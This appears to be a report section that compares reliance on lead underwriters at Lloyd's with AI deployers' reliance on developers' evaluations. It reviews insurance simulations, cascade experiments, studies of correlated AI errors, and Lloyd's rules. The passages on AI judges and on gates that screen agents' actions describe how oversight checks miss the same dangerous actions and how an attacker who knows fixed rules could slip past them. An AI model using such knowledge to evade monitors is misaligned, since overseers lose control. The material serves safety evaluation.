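#### Reinsurance and safety margins

Reinsurance slightly reduced large failures when all firms used the same risk model, but increased them by 17% to 27% when firms used two or more between them. With four models and half the safety margin, it nearly doubled the number of large failures. When a reinsurer fails, all its clients lose cover they were counting on, so firms with different risk models can still fail together. Deployers could have a similar problem if they test an AI model in different ways but all depend on the same developer's filter to block dangerous outputs.

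The safety margin mattered more than the number of models. Firms with four models and half the margin had 10,323 large failures, well over twice as many as firms with one model and the full margin. This fits the size of the errors, since a firm that underestimates a danger by half but holds twice the capital it thinks it needs has enough for one catastrophe, even in the region it misjudges. The firm is still exposed to a second catastrophe soon after the first, because the capital rule does not account for one.

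Restricting what an AI system may do gives a deployer a similar margin but makes the system less useful, just as insurers with a larger margin can cover fewer customers with the same capital. The restrictions can limit the harm from an undiscovered flaw if they cover the uses that the flaw affects.

#### A favourable case for diversity

The design favours diversity about as much as any design could. In each region, exactly one of the four models underestimates the risk, so no two models make this mistake together. The correlation between any two models' errors is −1/3, the lowest that four equally good assessors can all have with one another. Real catastrophe models mostly come from a few vendors and draw on much the same science and storm records, so they probably underestimate the risk in some of the same places. Two evaluations of an AI model that use the same benchmarks would have a similar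 overlap. The 63% reduction is therefore closer to the most that diversity could achieve than to a realistic estimate.

Heinrich and colleagues' main result held in smaller sets of runs with other interest rates, contract lengths and error sizes. They don't report varying how far the models' errors overlap, which a deployer would most want to know about. They call their simulated world "entirely hypothetical" because they chose plausible values instead of fitting it to a real market.

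Each simulated firm uses only one of the four risk models. If every firm instead averaged all four, its estimate for each region would be about 1.6 times the true risk, because one model gives half the true risk there and the other three give double. All firms would then share one judgement. They would be too cautious, but none would underestimate the risk in any region, so they would no longer be overexposed in the same place. The danger in the simulation comes from sharing one assessor's errors, and an industry that shared a pooled assessment could do better than one in which each firm trusted a different flawed model.

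### Splitting each risk between a lead and followers

In that simulation every property has one insurer. *Exploring the Dynamics of the Specialty Insurance Market* (Olmez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates the lead-and-follow arrangement at Lloyd's, drawing on interviews with staff at Ki and Brit, two insurers there.

The simulated market has five syndicates and 25 brokers, and runs for 50 years. All risks are alike. Each produces a claim about once in ten years, and the average claim is $3 million, so the fair premium is $300,000 a year. The syndicates have to learn this from claims. Each sets its price by weighting its own past claims and the market average equally.

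A broker asks two syndicates for a quote, and the cheaper one becomes the lead, normally with 50% of the risk. The broker also approaches up to five syndicates as followers, whose default share is 10%. A follower calculates its own price in the same way as a lead, then chooses how large a share (or "line") to take by comparing that price with the one on offer. If the followers together ask for more than is left, each gets proportionally less.

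The study describes this comparison as dividing the follower's price by the lead's, and giving the follower a larger share if the result is above one. This seems backwards, because a follower that would have charged $330,000 should want a smaller share of a risk that the lead has priced at $300,000. The mistake may be only in the description. If the program does the same, its followers put the most money into the risks they consider most underpriced. The main results probably don't depend on this, because the syndicates' prices ended up close together.

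Olmez and colleagues compared this market with one in which a single syndicate took each risk. With a lead and followers, prices stayed much closer to $300,000, and the syndicates' loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) rose and fell together. No syndicate failed, but at least one did in the other market. In the 2024 journal version of the study, they described the syndicates' losses as "less volatile and more coupled".

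The syndicates' prices became alike because they all moved closer to the right price. Syndicates that share the same risks see the same claims, and each has more claims to learn from than it would have had alone. Sharing risks has this effect only if experience corrects mistakes, which it does in the simulation because the true risk never changes and claims arrive regularly.

The lead-and-follow version also leaves out catastrophes, which other versions of the simulation include, so it can't show what happens when a rare event reveals that everyone's price was wrong. Olmez and colleagues call their results "strong quantitative justification" for the structure of Lloyd's, which is too strong a claim for a few runs of an uncalibrated model without reinsurance. In a blog post, Tua (2023), a co-author who works at Ki, calls the model a simplistic proof of concept.

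#### When the cheapest insurer leads

Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, did include catastrophes. They ran a market of six insurers and 30 brokers 100 times, for 50 years each. The insurers know that their catastrophe models may be wrong, and differ in how they respond. Each has a caution level α, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. When deciding how much capital to hold, it multiplies the probability of a ruinous loss by

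α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0.1

An insurer with α = 1 therefore uses the full probability, one with α = 0.5 uses 55% of it, and one with α = 0 uses 10%. A less cautious insurer holds less capital and charges a lower premium. A factor of 1 represents a model that matches the true losses, so the most cautious insurers are accurate and all the others underestimate the risk.

In one version of the market, the insurer with the lowest quote takes the whole risk. In the other, that insurer leads with 50% of the risk, and the program picks followers at random from the other willing insurers. Each follower takes 10% on the lead's terms, and the lead keeps any share the followers don't fill. With only six insurers, the random draw often makes no difference, because all five of the others are needed to fill the followers' half.

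Lead-and-follow reduced bankruptcies, and eliminated them when every insurer had α = 1. It also increased the number of contracts. When all insurers started with the same capital, the average number of contracts stayed below 1,250 if one insurer took each risk, but exceeded 1,250 at every caution level if insurers shared risks. With three large and three small insurers, the market without sharing built up 1.5 times as much capital but still had more bankruptcies.

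Bi and colleagues also let insurers change their caution level each year. The program simulated the profits from different combinations of choices and picked the most stable one, in which no insurer would gain by switching. Insurers chose to be more cautious when they shared risks, and the sizes of the shares suggest why. If the cheapest insurer takes everything, an insurer that undercuts a rival raises its share of a risk from nothing to 100%. With a lead and followers, it raises its share from 10% to 50%, so it gains less from a reckless quote. This advantage comes from how insurers divide the business, not from how good the lead's judgement is.

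### Sharing losses and sharing errors

Heinrich and colleagues found that insurers using the same risk model fail together. In the other two studies, firms that followed a lead insurer became safer, and in one of them their results also became more alike. These findings are compatible because the firms in the first study shared a risk model, while those in the other two shared the lead insurer's judgement.

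Suppose five insurers cover five independent risks, each with a 10% chance of a £100 million loss, and an insurer fails if it loses more than £50 million. If each insurer takes one whole risk, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If each takes a fifth of every risk, an insurer fails only if at least three of the five losses occur, a 0.9% chance. All five insurers then have identical losses, so the chance that they all fail is also 0.9%. Splitting the risks therefore reduces each insurer's chance of failing by a factor of more than ten, but makes it more than 800 times as likely that all five fail.

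That is usually a good trade, since the average number of failures falls from 0.5 to 0.04. Now suppose all five insurers have made the same mistake, and the true chance of each loss is 30%. Insurers that split the risks then have a 16% chance of failing, which is about 19 times what they expected but still lower than the 30% they would face with one whole risk each. If they split five hundred such risks instead of five, luck would hardly matter, and every insurer would pay out about three times what it had planned for, because splitting the risks doesn't correct an estimate they all got wrong.

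The two lead-and-follow studies also differ in whether followers inherit the lead's mistake. In Bi and colleagues' simulation they do, because a lead that underestimates catastrophes can set a low premium, and followers must accept that premium if they join. They still decide how much capital to hold. In Olmez and colleagues' simulation, followers have their own price and respond by changing the size of their share, so they can limit their exposure to a bad quote, provided they take a smaller share when the lead's price is below their own. Neither study includes a lead with a lasting false belief that some followers have the evidence to correct. Bi and colleagues' insurers all consider the same range of possible model errors and differ only in caution, while Olmez and colleagues' syndicates gradually learn the right price.

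None of these studies gave the firms in a lead-and-follow market different risk models. Doing so might produce worse results than Heinrich and colleagues found. Their firms all charge the same premium, but if firms quoted their own prices and the cheapest led, the lead in each region would tend to be a firm whose model underestimates the risk there. Every region would then tend to be underpriced, even with four different models in the market. Random errors have the same effect. If six insurers' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%, the lowest will on average be about 13% too low. Real brokers also care about a lead's reputation, which should reduce this problem.

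A deployer who picks, from several AI models, the one with the most reassuring system card has the same problem, because the most favourable evaluation is more likely than the others to have missed something. Having several developers to choose from helps only if the deployer can tell whether a better result comes from a safer model or a more lenient test.

### What deployers share

The protection in the two lead-and-follow studies comes largely from insurers splitting losses, which AI deployers don't do. A hospital can't swap nine tenths of the risk to its patients for small shares in the risks of nine other hospitals. It can buy liability insurance, which spreads the cost of compensation, but the injuries still happen to its own patients. Deployers who rely on one developer's evaluation share its errors without pooling their losses, so the good results for lead-and-follow in these simulations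 give them almost no reason for confidence.

The study of risk models is a closer match if one compares a risk model to an evaluation of an AI model, since both assess a danger. The AI model itself is the source of the danger. If four hospitals use the same AI model and each commissions a different evaluation, a flaw that all four evaluations missed can still harm all of them. Different judgements protected the simulated insurers because they led to different decisions about where to do business. Similarly, a hospital whose own test finds a weakness benefits only if it then uses the model differently, or not at all.

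In all three simulations, the researchers chose how large the errors were and who shared them. The results can therefore show what follows from a shared error, but not how often developers' evaluations are wrong or how often a deployer's own test would miss the same flaw. The simulated insurers also bear the losses from their own mistakes, so even a simulation fitted perfectly to Lloyd's would not represent deployers whose systems mainly harm outsiders.

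## Experiments on following others and on whether separate checks fail separately

In the models and simulations described so far, the researchers set how much people copied each other and how much their errors overlapped. Other researchers have measured both in practice. Economists have paid people to guess in turn, to see how readily they copy. Computer scientists have counted how often separately written programs, or different AI models, make the same mistakes.

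### How readily people copy

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the cascade model as an experiment with two urns. Two thirds of the balls in urn A were type a, and two thirds in urn B were type b. The experimenters secretly picked an urn and showed each person one ball from it in private. People then took turns guessing the urn in public, and earned money if they were right. In theory, two matching guesses at the start are enough to begin a cascade.

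Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses favored one urn. About one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn, given how much each ball reveals and assuming people trust their own ball whenever the evidence is balanced.

The balls were free, but a deployer has to pay for a test. In *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged people a small price for each private signal. In theory, only the first person should buy one, because the rest can copy her for free. People bought too many signals, but they bought fewer as a cascade went on. Kübler and Weizsäcker estimate that people follow only short chains of reasoning about what others know, and that their inferences get noisier with each step. If someone can't tell whether the person before her had evidence or was copying, she has some reason to pay for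 her own signal.

So the problem of every deployer waiting for another to test may be milder than theory implies, at least when tests are cheap. The experiment is weaker evidence about a £20,000 test, since a firm will probably think harder about that cost than a student does about a small fee.

#### Do people copy too much?

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and compared participants' choices with those that would have paid best. When following others was the better choice, participants failed to do so more often than not. The average participant abandoned her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified abandoning it.

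Part of this came from his method of working out the best choice in each situation from how often it had been right in the data. Many situations came up only a few dozen times, so a signal that is right two thirds of the time might by chance have been right in only half of them. The method would then count people as mistaken for trusting it. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed how large this effect could be by simulating players who had accurate beliefs and seldom slipped. When following others was the best choice, these players did so 88% of the time, but Weizsäcker's method would have given a figure of 61%.

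Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis on nearly the same data (30,683 decisions by 2,948 people), using the true odds, which the experimenters had told everyone.

| | Weizsäcker's method | True odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that own signal is wrong at which people drop it | 68% | 61% |
| Best choice made when following others pays | 44% | 60% |

People still trusted themselves too much, but it cost them little because most of their mistakes were in close decisions. They earned 87% of what they could have earned when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias.

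These results are evidence against the claim that people naturally follow others blindly, but not against the theory of cascades, in which people copy only as much as the evidence justifies and information is still lost. A little stubbornness may help the group. Someone who sticks to her own signal gives up some of her expected pay, but everyone after her learns what the signal was, much as they would from one of Sgroi's guinea pigs.

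Most of these experiments gave everyone equally good signals, so they could not show what happens when the person who should speak up knows more than the crowd. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) tested this. Seven people guessed publicly, one after another, with signals that were right 67% of the time. Eight others saw those guesses and made their own privately, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

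People in the public queue soon start to copy, so even a long run of matching guesses carried no more information than two signals. Two contrary 67% signals give odds of 4 to 1 against you, but an 86% signal gives odds of 6 to 1 in your favour, so anyone with an 86% signal should have ignored the crowd. Yet the average person with an 86% signal followed the majority when the contrary guesses outnumbered the others by at least four. People with these signals would have earned more if they had never seen the guesses. People with 57% signals made the opposite mistake. They followed a single contrary guess only slightly more often than their own signal, although they had much more to gain from following the guess.

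This is the correlation neglect described in the theory section, where people count each copier as new evidence. March and Ziegelmeyer also cite a 2015 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker that found strong evidence of the same mistake. A hospital has most reason to worry about it when it has tested a model carefully on its own notes, found a problem, and then noticed that every other hospital is using the model without complaint.

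#### Following someone with a reputation

Laboratory subjects usually know nothing about the people who guess before them, whereas an underwriter chooses to follow a lead because of the lead's reputation. In a variation on March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, subjects knew that the public guesses came from computers that reasoned perfectly. March and Ziegelmeyer classed 44% of the subjects as conformists, who tend to herd too much, compared with 34% when other people made the guesses. The difference suggests that doubt about other people's reasoning helps keep people from copying too much. An underwriter following a respected lead, or a deployer reading a famous laboratory's system card, has less of that doubt.

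However, professionals may be better at telling good public information from bad, as Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) found in *Information Cascades* when they compared traders and other professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with students. But laboratory experiments leave out the career risk of being wrong alone, which could make a professional follow a lead she privately doubts.

A system card is more like a product review than a series of guesses, and Conlon, Healy and Yoon (2016) ran a cascade experiment with reviews. Buyers left ratings that were informative but noisy. In theory, ratings can backfire, because a few bad ones may stop everybody from buying, and then nobody writes the new ratings that could correct them. In the experiment, any such effect was small compared with a strong tendency to buy even when the public information was unfavourable. Perhaps participants bought because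 they had come to the laboratory wanting to do something. A firm with an AI budget and a deadline for spending it could likewise buy a model despite a discouraging system card.

All of these subjects had, or could get, some evidence of their own. A deployer that runs no tests has no evidence of its own to give too much or too little weight.

### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programs written separately to one specification. Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, and attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts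 of the problem.

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this can happen without any copying. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on 41% of the hard inputs and 1% of the easy ones. Each fails 5% of the time overall, so one would expect both to fail together on 0.25% of inputs (5% × 5%). But even if they fail independently on any given input, the joint rate is

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.7%

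which is nearly seven times as high. In general, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between how hard each finds the inputs. The covariance is positive whenever the same inputs are hard for both.

It can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that programs built by deliberately different methods could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, if a different tenth of the inputs were hard for the second program, the two would fail together only 0.09% of the time.

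Keeping assessors apart therefore prevents cascades but does not make their errors independent. Ghanem argues that standards for checking software have relied on the wrong kind of separation. The main one, IEEE 1012, covers the checker's technical, managerial and financial independence from the builder. Two firms could meet all three conditions and still miss the same faults because both use the same AI model. In 2026 two groups repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and, by Ghanem's account, again found that many failures coincided.

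### AI models that make the same mistakes

If AI models from different companies made different mistakes, a deployer could use one to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer.

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
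|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models should give the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the rest, and an error in the answer key would make every model that knew the right answer look wrong in the same way. But some pairs agreed far more often than these effects could explain. Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

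Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, overlapped more than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which accounts for accurate models agreeing more often simply because both are right. It also uses the probability that a model gives to each answer as well as its final choice. The models in both studies are old, but the overlap among more accurate models gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more varied.

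Kim and colleagues also simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of a shared pool of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Using several models varied the decisions much less than expected from the number of models.

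#### Judges that resemble what they judge

In safety evaluations, developers and outside testers often use one AI model to grade another's answers because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow. Shared errors matter here because a grading model that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct.

Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. A deployer that grades a model with another model from the same developer should therefore expect an inflated score.

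### Panels of AI judges

A common remedy is to have several judges vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven companies as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the answer most common among 100 people counted as correct.

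The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula in the theory section, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could never raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

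Agreement among the judges was also much weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, where the most common answer isn't clearly right. But this can't fully explain the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 1.99 on another task, in which they chose the better of two responses and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

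Using different companies' models hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

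Some panels of judges do better than two independent votes from nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The shared errors still affected conclusions. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analyst treated the judges as independent.

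A different kind of AI judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a separate type of product for grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors, and the errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to the vendors' more advanced models. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading, and unwritten conventions among the human graders that were unavailable to any of the AI judges, but the data could not distinguish between them.

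### A check of a different kind

A check that isn't an AI model may do better. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied "gates", which inspect an AI agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. An agent that can use software tools might delete a database or publish a password, and developers often put several gates in a row, hoping a later one will catch what an earlier one misses. Yang tested four language-model judges and one set of 174 fixed rules, which search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

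Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these dangerous actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

To compare such pairs, Yang asks how many independent gates would let through as many dangerous actions as the pair did. If g is the typical miss rate of the gates (their geometric mean) and P is the rate at which all of them miss together, the answer is

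ln P / ln g

Two independent gates would score 2. The two judges with 10.5% miss rates score 1.32, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent gate would have. The results for all the pairs are below, with an action counted as missed unless the gate blocked it outright.

| Pair | Dangerous actions both missed, out of 560 | Equivalent independent gates |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
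| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

This is encouraging, but the rules had some advantages. They had been tuned on one of the three sets of actions and patched after failures in another. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those sets and 53% in the third, which covered cloud services and other areas that the rules weren't written for. In the third set they were also less clearly independent of the judges, because they didn't pass the statistical test for independence that Yang had set in advance. The most one can say is that the test found no correlation. Also, nobody was trying to get past the gates, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

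Instead of allowing or blocking an action, a gate could ask for a human to review it, and some results depended on whether such a request counted as a catch. One judge asked for review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those requests count as catches, and 9.8% if they don't. A deployer that relies on this judge gets the lower figure only if a person actually reviews those actions and does it well.

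#### Hard cases or shared training?

Errors could coincide because some cases are hard for any assessor, or because the assessors learned the same wrong things. Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses. But Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, who may not find the same things hard as an AI model does, while Yang measured it by the errors of other gates. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the true share.

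A deployer choosing a second check is probably better off with a different method than with another language model, whether the shared errors come from similar training or from cases that are hard for any language model. A model from another company may well have had similar training, and it will also do poorly on the hard cases.

### What a deployer's own test adds

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and the developer's evaluation misses 20 of them. A deployer then runs a test that would also miss 20 of the 100. The number of flaws both tests miss depends on how correlated their misses are.

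| Correlation | Flaws that both miss | Share of the developer's misses that the deployer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.21 (Hossain and colleagues' judges) | 7 | 63% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's judges) | 10 | 49% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

The two middle rows use correlations between AI judges, and the correlation between a developer's evaluation and a deployer's could be higher or lower. At these correlations, a second test still catches about half or more of what the developer missed, so it may well be worth running, though it is worth less than its own accuracy suggests.

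The bottom row shows what a deployer gets by repeating the developer's test. If it runs the same public benchmark, a flaw the benchmark doesn't cover will stay hidden. If it writes new questions but grades them with the same judge model, the judge will pass the same bad answers. Changing both the benchmark and the judge still won't help if the two tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, for instance that harm always shows up within a single conversation.

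A deployer can also lose independence by reading the system card first. Ghanem makes this point about people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view, and it seems likely to apply to testers who start from the developer's list of dangers. It may be better for someone who knows the work, such as a ward nurse or a payments clerk, to write down what could go wrong before anybody opens the card.

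Making a test more accurate doesn't necessarily make it more useful as a second check. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A deployer that improves its test by adding the dangers in the developer's report is likely to get the same result.

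Deployers can measure some of this themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of examples with trusted answers, to find out which errors a group of judges share. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. For example, a hospital could have its doctors plant errors in some discharge summaries, and collect other summaries in which the doctors had found errors made by the AI model. An automatic checker might miss 10% of the planted errors but 30% of the model's own, which are the kind it is meant to catch.

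## Surveys and market rules: what following underwriters leave to the lead

A following underwriter at Lloyd's can price a risk, read the policy and investigate claims itself, or leave some of that work to the lead. In late 2025 the consultancy Oxbow Partners asked people in the market how leads and followers divide this work. The Lloyd's Market Association, whose members include the firms that run the syndicates, commissioned the study and published it in February 2026. Oxbow interviewed 41 people (23 from insurers, 15 from brokers and three from elsewhere) and received survey responses from 49 insurers and 11 brokers.

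Both organisations have an interest in the findings. The Association represents insurers that would like to cut duplicated work, and Oxbow sells them the kind of strategic advice the report recommends. The interviewees were all chief executives, chief underwriters or others of similar rank, so their accounts of day-to-day underwriting are partly second-hand. The study also collected opinions rather than results, so it doesn't show whether followers who check less lose more.

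On an ordinary placement, followers rely on the lead most for claims, policy wording and the structure of the cover (how the insurers divide a possible loss into layers). Some also rely on its pricing and risk assessment. Followers, even those in a consortium, still arrange their own reinsurance, set their own reserves for future claims, and track how much they could lose across all their policies. They have to do this tracking themselves because a lead pricing a hotel on the Florida coast doesn't know that a follower already insures forty others nearby.

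How much a follower checks depends largely on the role it wants. Followers that could have led the risk themselves usually price it independently. Those that only supply capacity, and that a broker could easily replace, may check much less if they trust the insurers listed above them on the slip.

Followers' trust in a lead comes mostly from reputation and market talk. Only a few insurers rate leads by structured criteria, such as past results, the type of business, and how much of the record belongs to the firm rather than to an individual who might leave. Interviewees showed almost no support for having Lloyd's accredit leads. They feared that accreditation would protect established firms from challengers, and asked what would happen to a lead's status if its team resigned mid-year. So followers who review a risk only briefly have often not assessed the lead very systematically either.

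### How much more followers might hand over

The survey asked which tasks a lead could perform on followers' behalf, and how likely this was.

| Task | Likely | Neither | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling claims | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| Checking the contract before it takes effect | 78% | 6% | 15% |
| Underwriting assessment | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Compliance and sanctions checks | 64% | 9% | 27% |
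| Pricing | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Dealing with the client | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| Entering data | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| Modelling catastrophes | 39% | 15% | 46% |

In the survey, 71% thought a lead could take over underwriting assessment, yet every interviewee rejected handing over all assessment of risk. The two results are less contradictory than they look. Respondents were asked what could happen, and someone can expect a change without wanting it for their own firm. Almost a fifth of them were brokers, who don't pay the claims, and some of the insurers presumably answered as leads, who would gain influence. Few would also say a follower is blindly following if it lets the lead assess individual risks but still chooses its leads carefully and limits what it will accept from them.

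The interviewees' unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a chief executive is unlikely to admit to blind following, and the ABN AMRO case showed that underwriters don't always obey their firms' rules. The interviews show what senior people think followers should do, and the survey suggests that many expect followers to do less of it.

Catastrophe modelling is the only task that more respondents thought unlikely to move to the lead than likely. That is encouraging, because a shared risk model made insurers fail together in Heinrich and colleagues' simulation. But followers who do their own modelling gain little independence if they buy their models from the same vendor as the lead. They may want to keep the task mainly because the results depend on what else they insure, as with the Florida hotels.

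### Leads that don't lead

Respondents said that they led 43% of their business by premium, on average. They described another 25% as "influential" following, where they help shape terms without leading, and 25% as merely supplying capacity. Oxbow thinks many of them overstate how much they lead. It doesn't estimate the true figures, but it concludes from its interviews that in much of the business insurers count as led, they sit at the top of the slip without shaping the risk.

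An insurer can quite easily count as a lead without having designed the cover. Large risks are insured in layers, each with its own lead, and the lead on a high layer, which pays only after a very large loss, may have had no part in the design. When insurers abroad have already arranged most of a deal, London can still have a "Lloyd's lead" for its part. A firm's internal records usually show only whether it led or followed, so they count all these roles equally as leading. Leading also carries prestige. One chief executive suggested a stricter test, under which a team small enough to fit in a black cab is not a true lead.

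A follower's influence is even harder to verify. Some interviewees called it a myth that soothes underwriters' pride. Brokers said they may like having a respected insurer further down the slip, ready to take over as lead, but that this gives the insurer no say over price or terms. Any influence followers have shrinks in a soft market, when insurers compete for business and a broker can replace one that asks for changes.

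Suppose a slip has one lead and nine followers, three of whom consider themselves influential. Counting the lead and those three as four opinions on the price would be a mistake if the three only looked over the lead's terms and the lead mainly accepted terms set by an insurer in Houston. The price would then reflect little more than one opinion, from a firm that may not be named on the slip. Each insurer could still sincerely report that somebody competent had examined the risk.

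### Consortia and automated following

Followers are also delegating more by contract. Consortia led by underwriters grew from 3% of Lloyd's premium in 2017 to 7% in 2024, according to Oxbow's analysis, though the Lloyd's Market Association's press release, *LMA report sets out to classify the future of lead and follow* (2026), gives the starting figure as 4%. Consortium members generally can't turn down individual risks, so they make their main decisions when they join and when they renew.

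In return, members usually get a nearly identical share of every risk the consortium insures. This protects them from a lead that keeps the good risks for itself and shares the bad ones, but not from a lead that misjudges all the risks.

Other followers automate their decisions. An algorithm might take 5% of any property risk that an approved lead has priced, up to a fixed limit, without an underwriter seeing it. Insurance Insider's *Smart-follow growth could squeeze traditional follow* reports a Lloyd's Market Association estimate that such "enhanced underwriting" accounted for about $5 billion, or 7% of Lloyd's premium, and could grow by 20% a year or more. At 20% it would double in about four years. The category also includes some arrangements that follow a broker's whole portfolio, and may overlap with consortia, so one can't simply add the two 7% figures.

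There may be fewer leads to follow in future. In the survey, 42% expected the number of leads to fall within two to three years, and 65% within five to ten. About 20% expected it to rise over either period. Those who expected a fall pointed to the growing cost of the expertise and claims staff that a lead needs. Mergers would reduce the number further. Oxbow thinks a soft market could speed up the decline, whereas panellists at the launch event, described in the Lloyd's Market Association's *The role of the lead underwriter* (2026), thought it might produce more leads.

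Interviewees disagreed on how many leads are enough. Some wanted 10 to 15 for each narrow type of business, while several brokers said three to five willing to quote would usually do, if insurers outside Lloyd's were also available. One advantage of having fewer leads is that the lowest quote will be less of an underestimate. With independent errors of 10%, the lowest of three quotes is about 8% too low on average, compared with 13% for the lowest of six. But each of three leads would set terms for twice as many slips as each of six, and if one has a mistaken view of, say, wildfire, its followers will share that view on all of those slips.

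### What Lloyd's and regulators expect

Lloyd's doesn't let followers substitute the lead's judgement for their own. It supervises syndicates against 13 principles, which replaced its earlier minimum standards. Under the first, on underwriting profitability, each syndicate should have an effective way of working out a sustainable price. Lloyd's says in *Principle 1* that it doesn't expect a "massive difference" between how it assesses pricing at leads and at followers. It looks hardest at larger syndicates, though it may take into account how much of a syndicate's business is following. A syndicate's overall grade can't be higher than its grade for underwriting profitability.

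A syndicate must be able to judge prices, but it need not price every risk from scratch. Lloyd's *Delegated Underwriting Guidance* describes what this might involve for followers that use algorithms or take a share of a broker's whole portfolio. They should vet the lead before joining, work out how dependent on it they will be, and keep both under review. They should also examine the lead's methods and challenge them where appropriate. Lloyd's warns that passive or blind following carries significant risk, partly because a large portfolio can hide a part that is doing badly. The guidance is not binding, and Lloyd's describes it as a framework for judgement, but it insists that followers remain accountable for the results however much they automate.

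Lloyd's points out that an insurer that follows automatically may be delegating twice, to the lead and to whoever operates the software. It suggests recording which version of the rules was used for each decision, sending unusual cases to a person, and having a way to pause the system. A deployer whose product switches automatically to a developer's newest model is in much the same position, and most of these precautions could also apply outside insurance.

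UK regulation further limits what followers can delegate. The Lloyd's Market Association says regulators expect followers to understand whether prices are adequate and to know their exposures in detail, even when algorithms do the underwriting. Each insurer must also meet the rules on money laundering and the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on the treatment of customers. Sanctions checks are hard to leave to a lead because each firm has its own tolerance for risk. A consortium contract can make the lead responsible for carrying out the checks, but the followers are still accountable for the outcome, and leads often send the most doubtful cases to the followers to decide for themselves.

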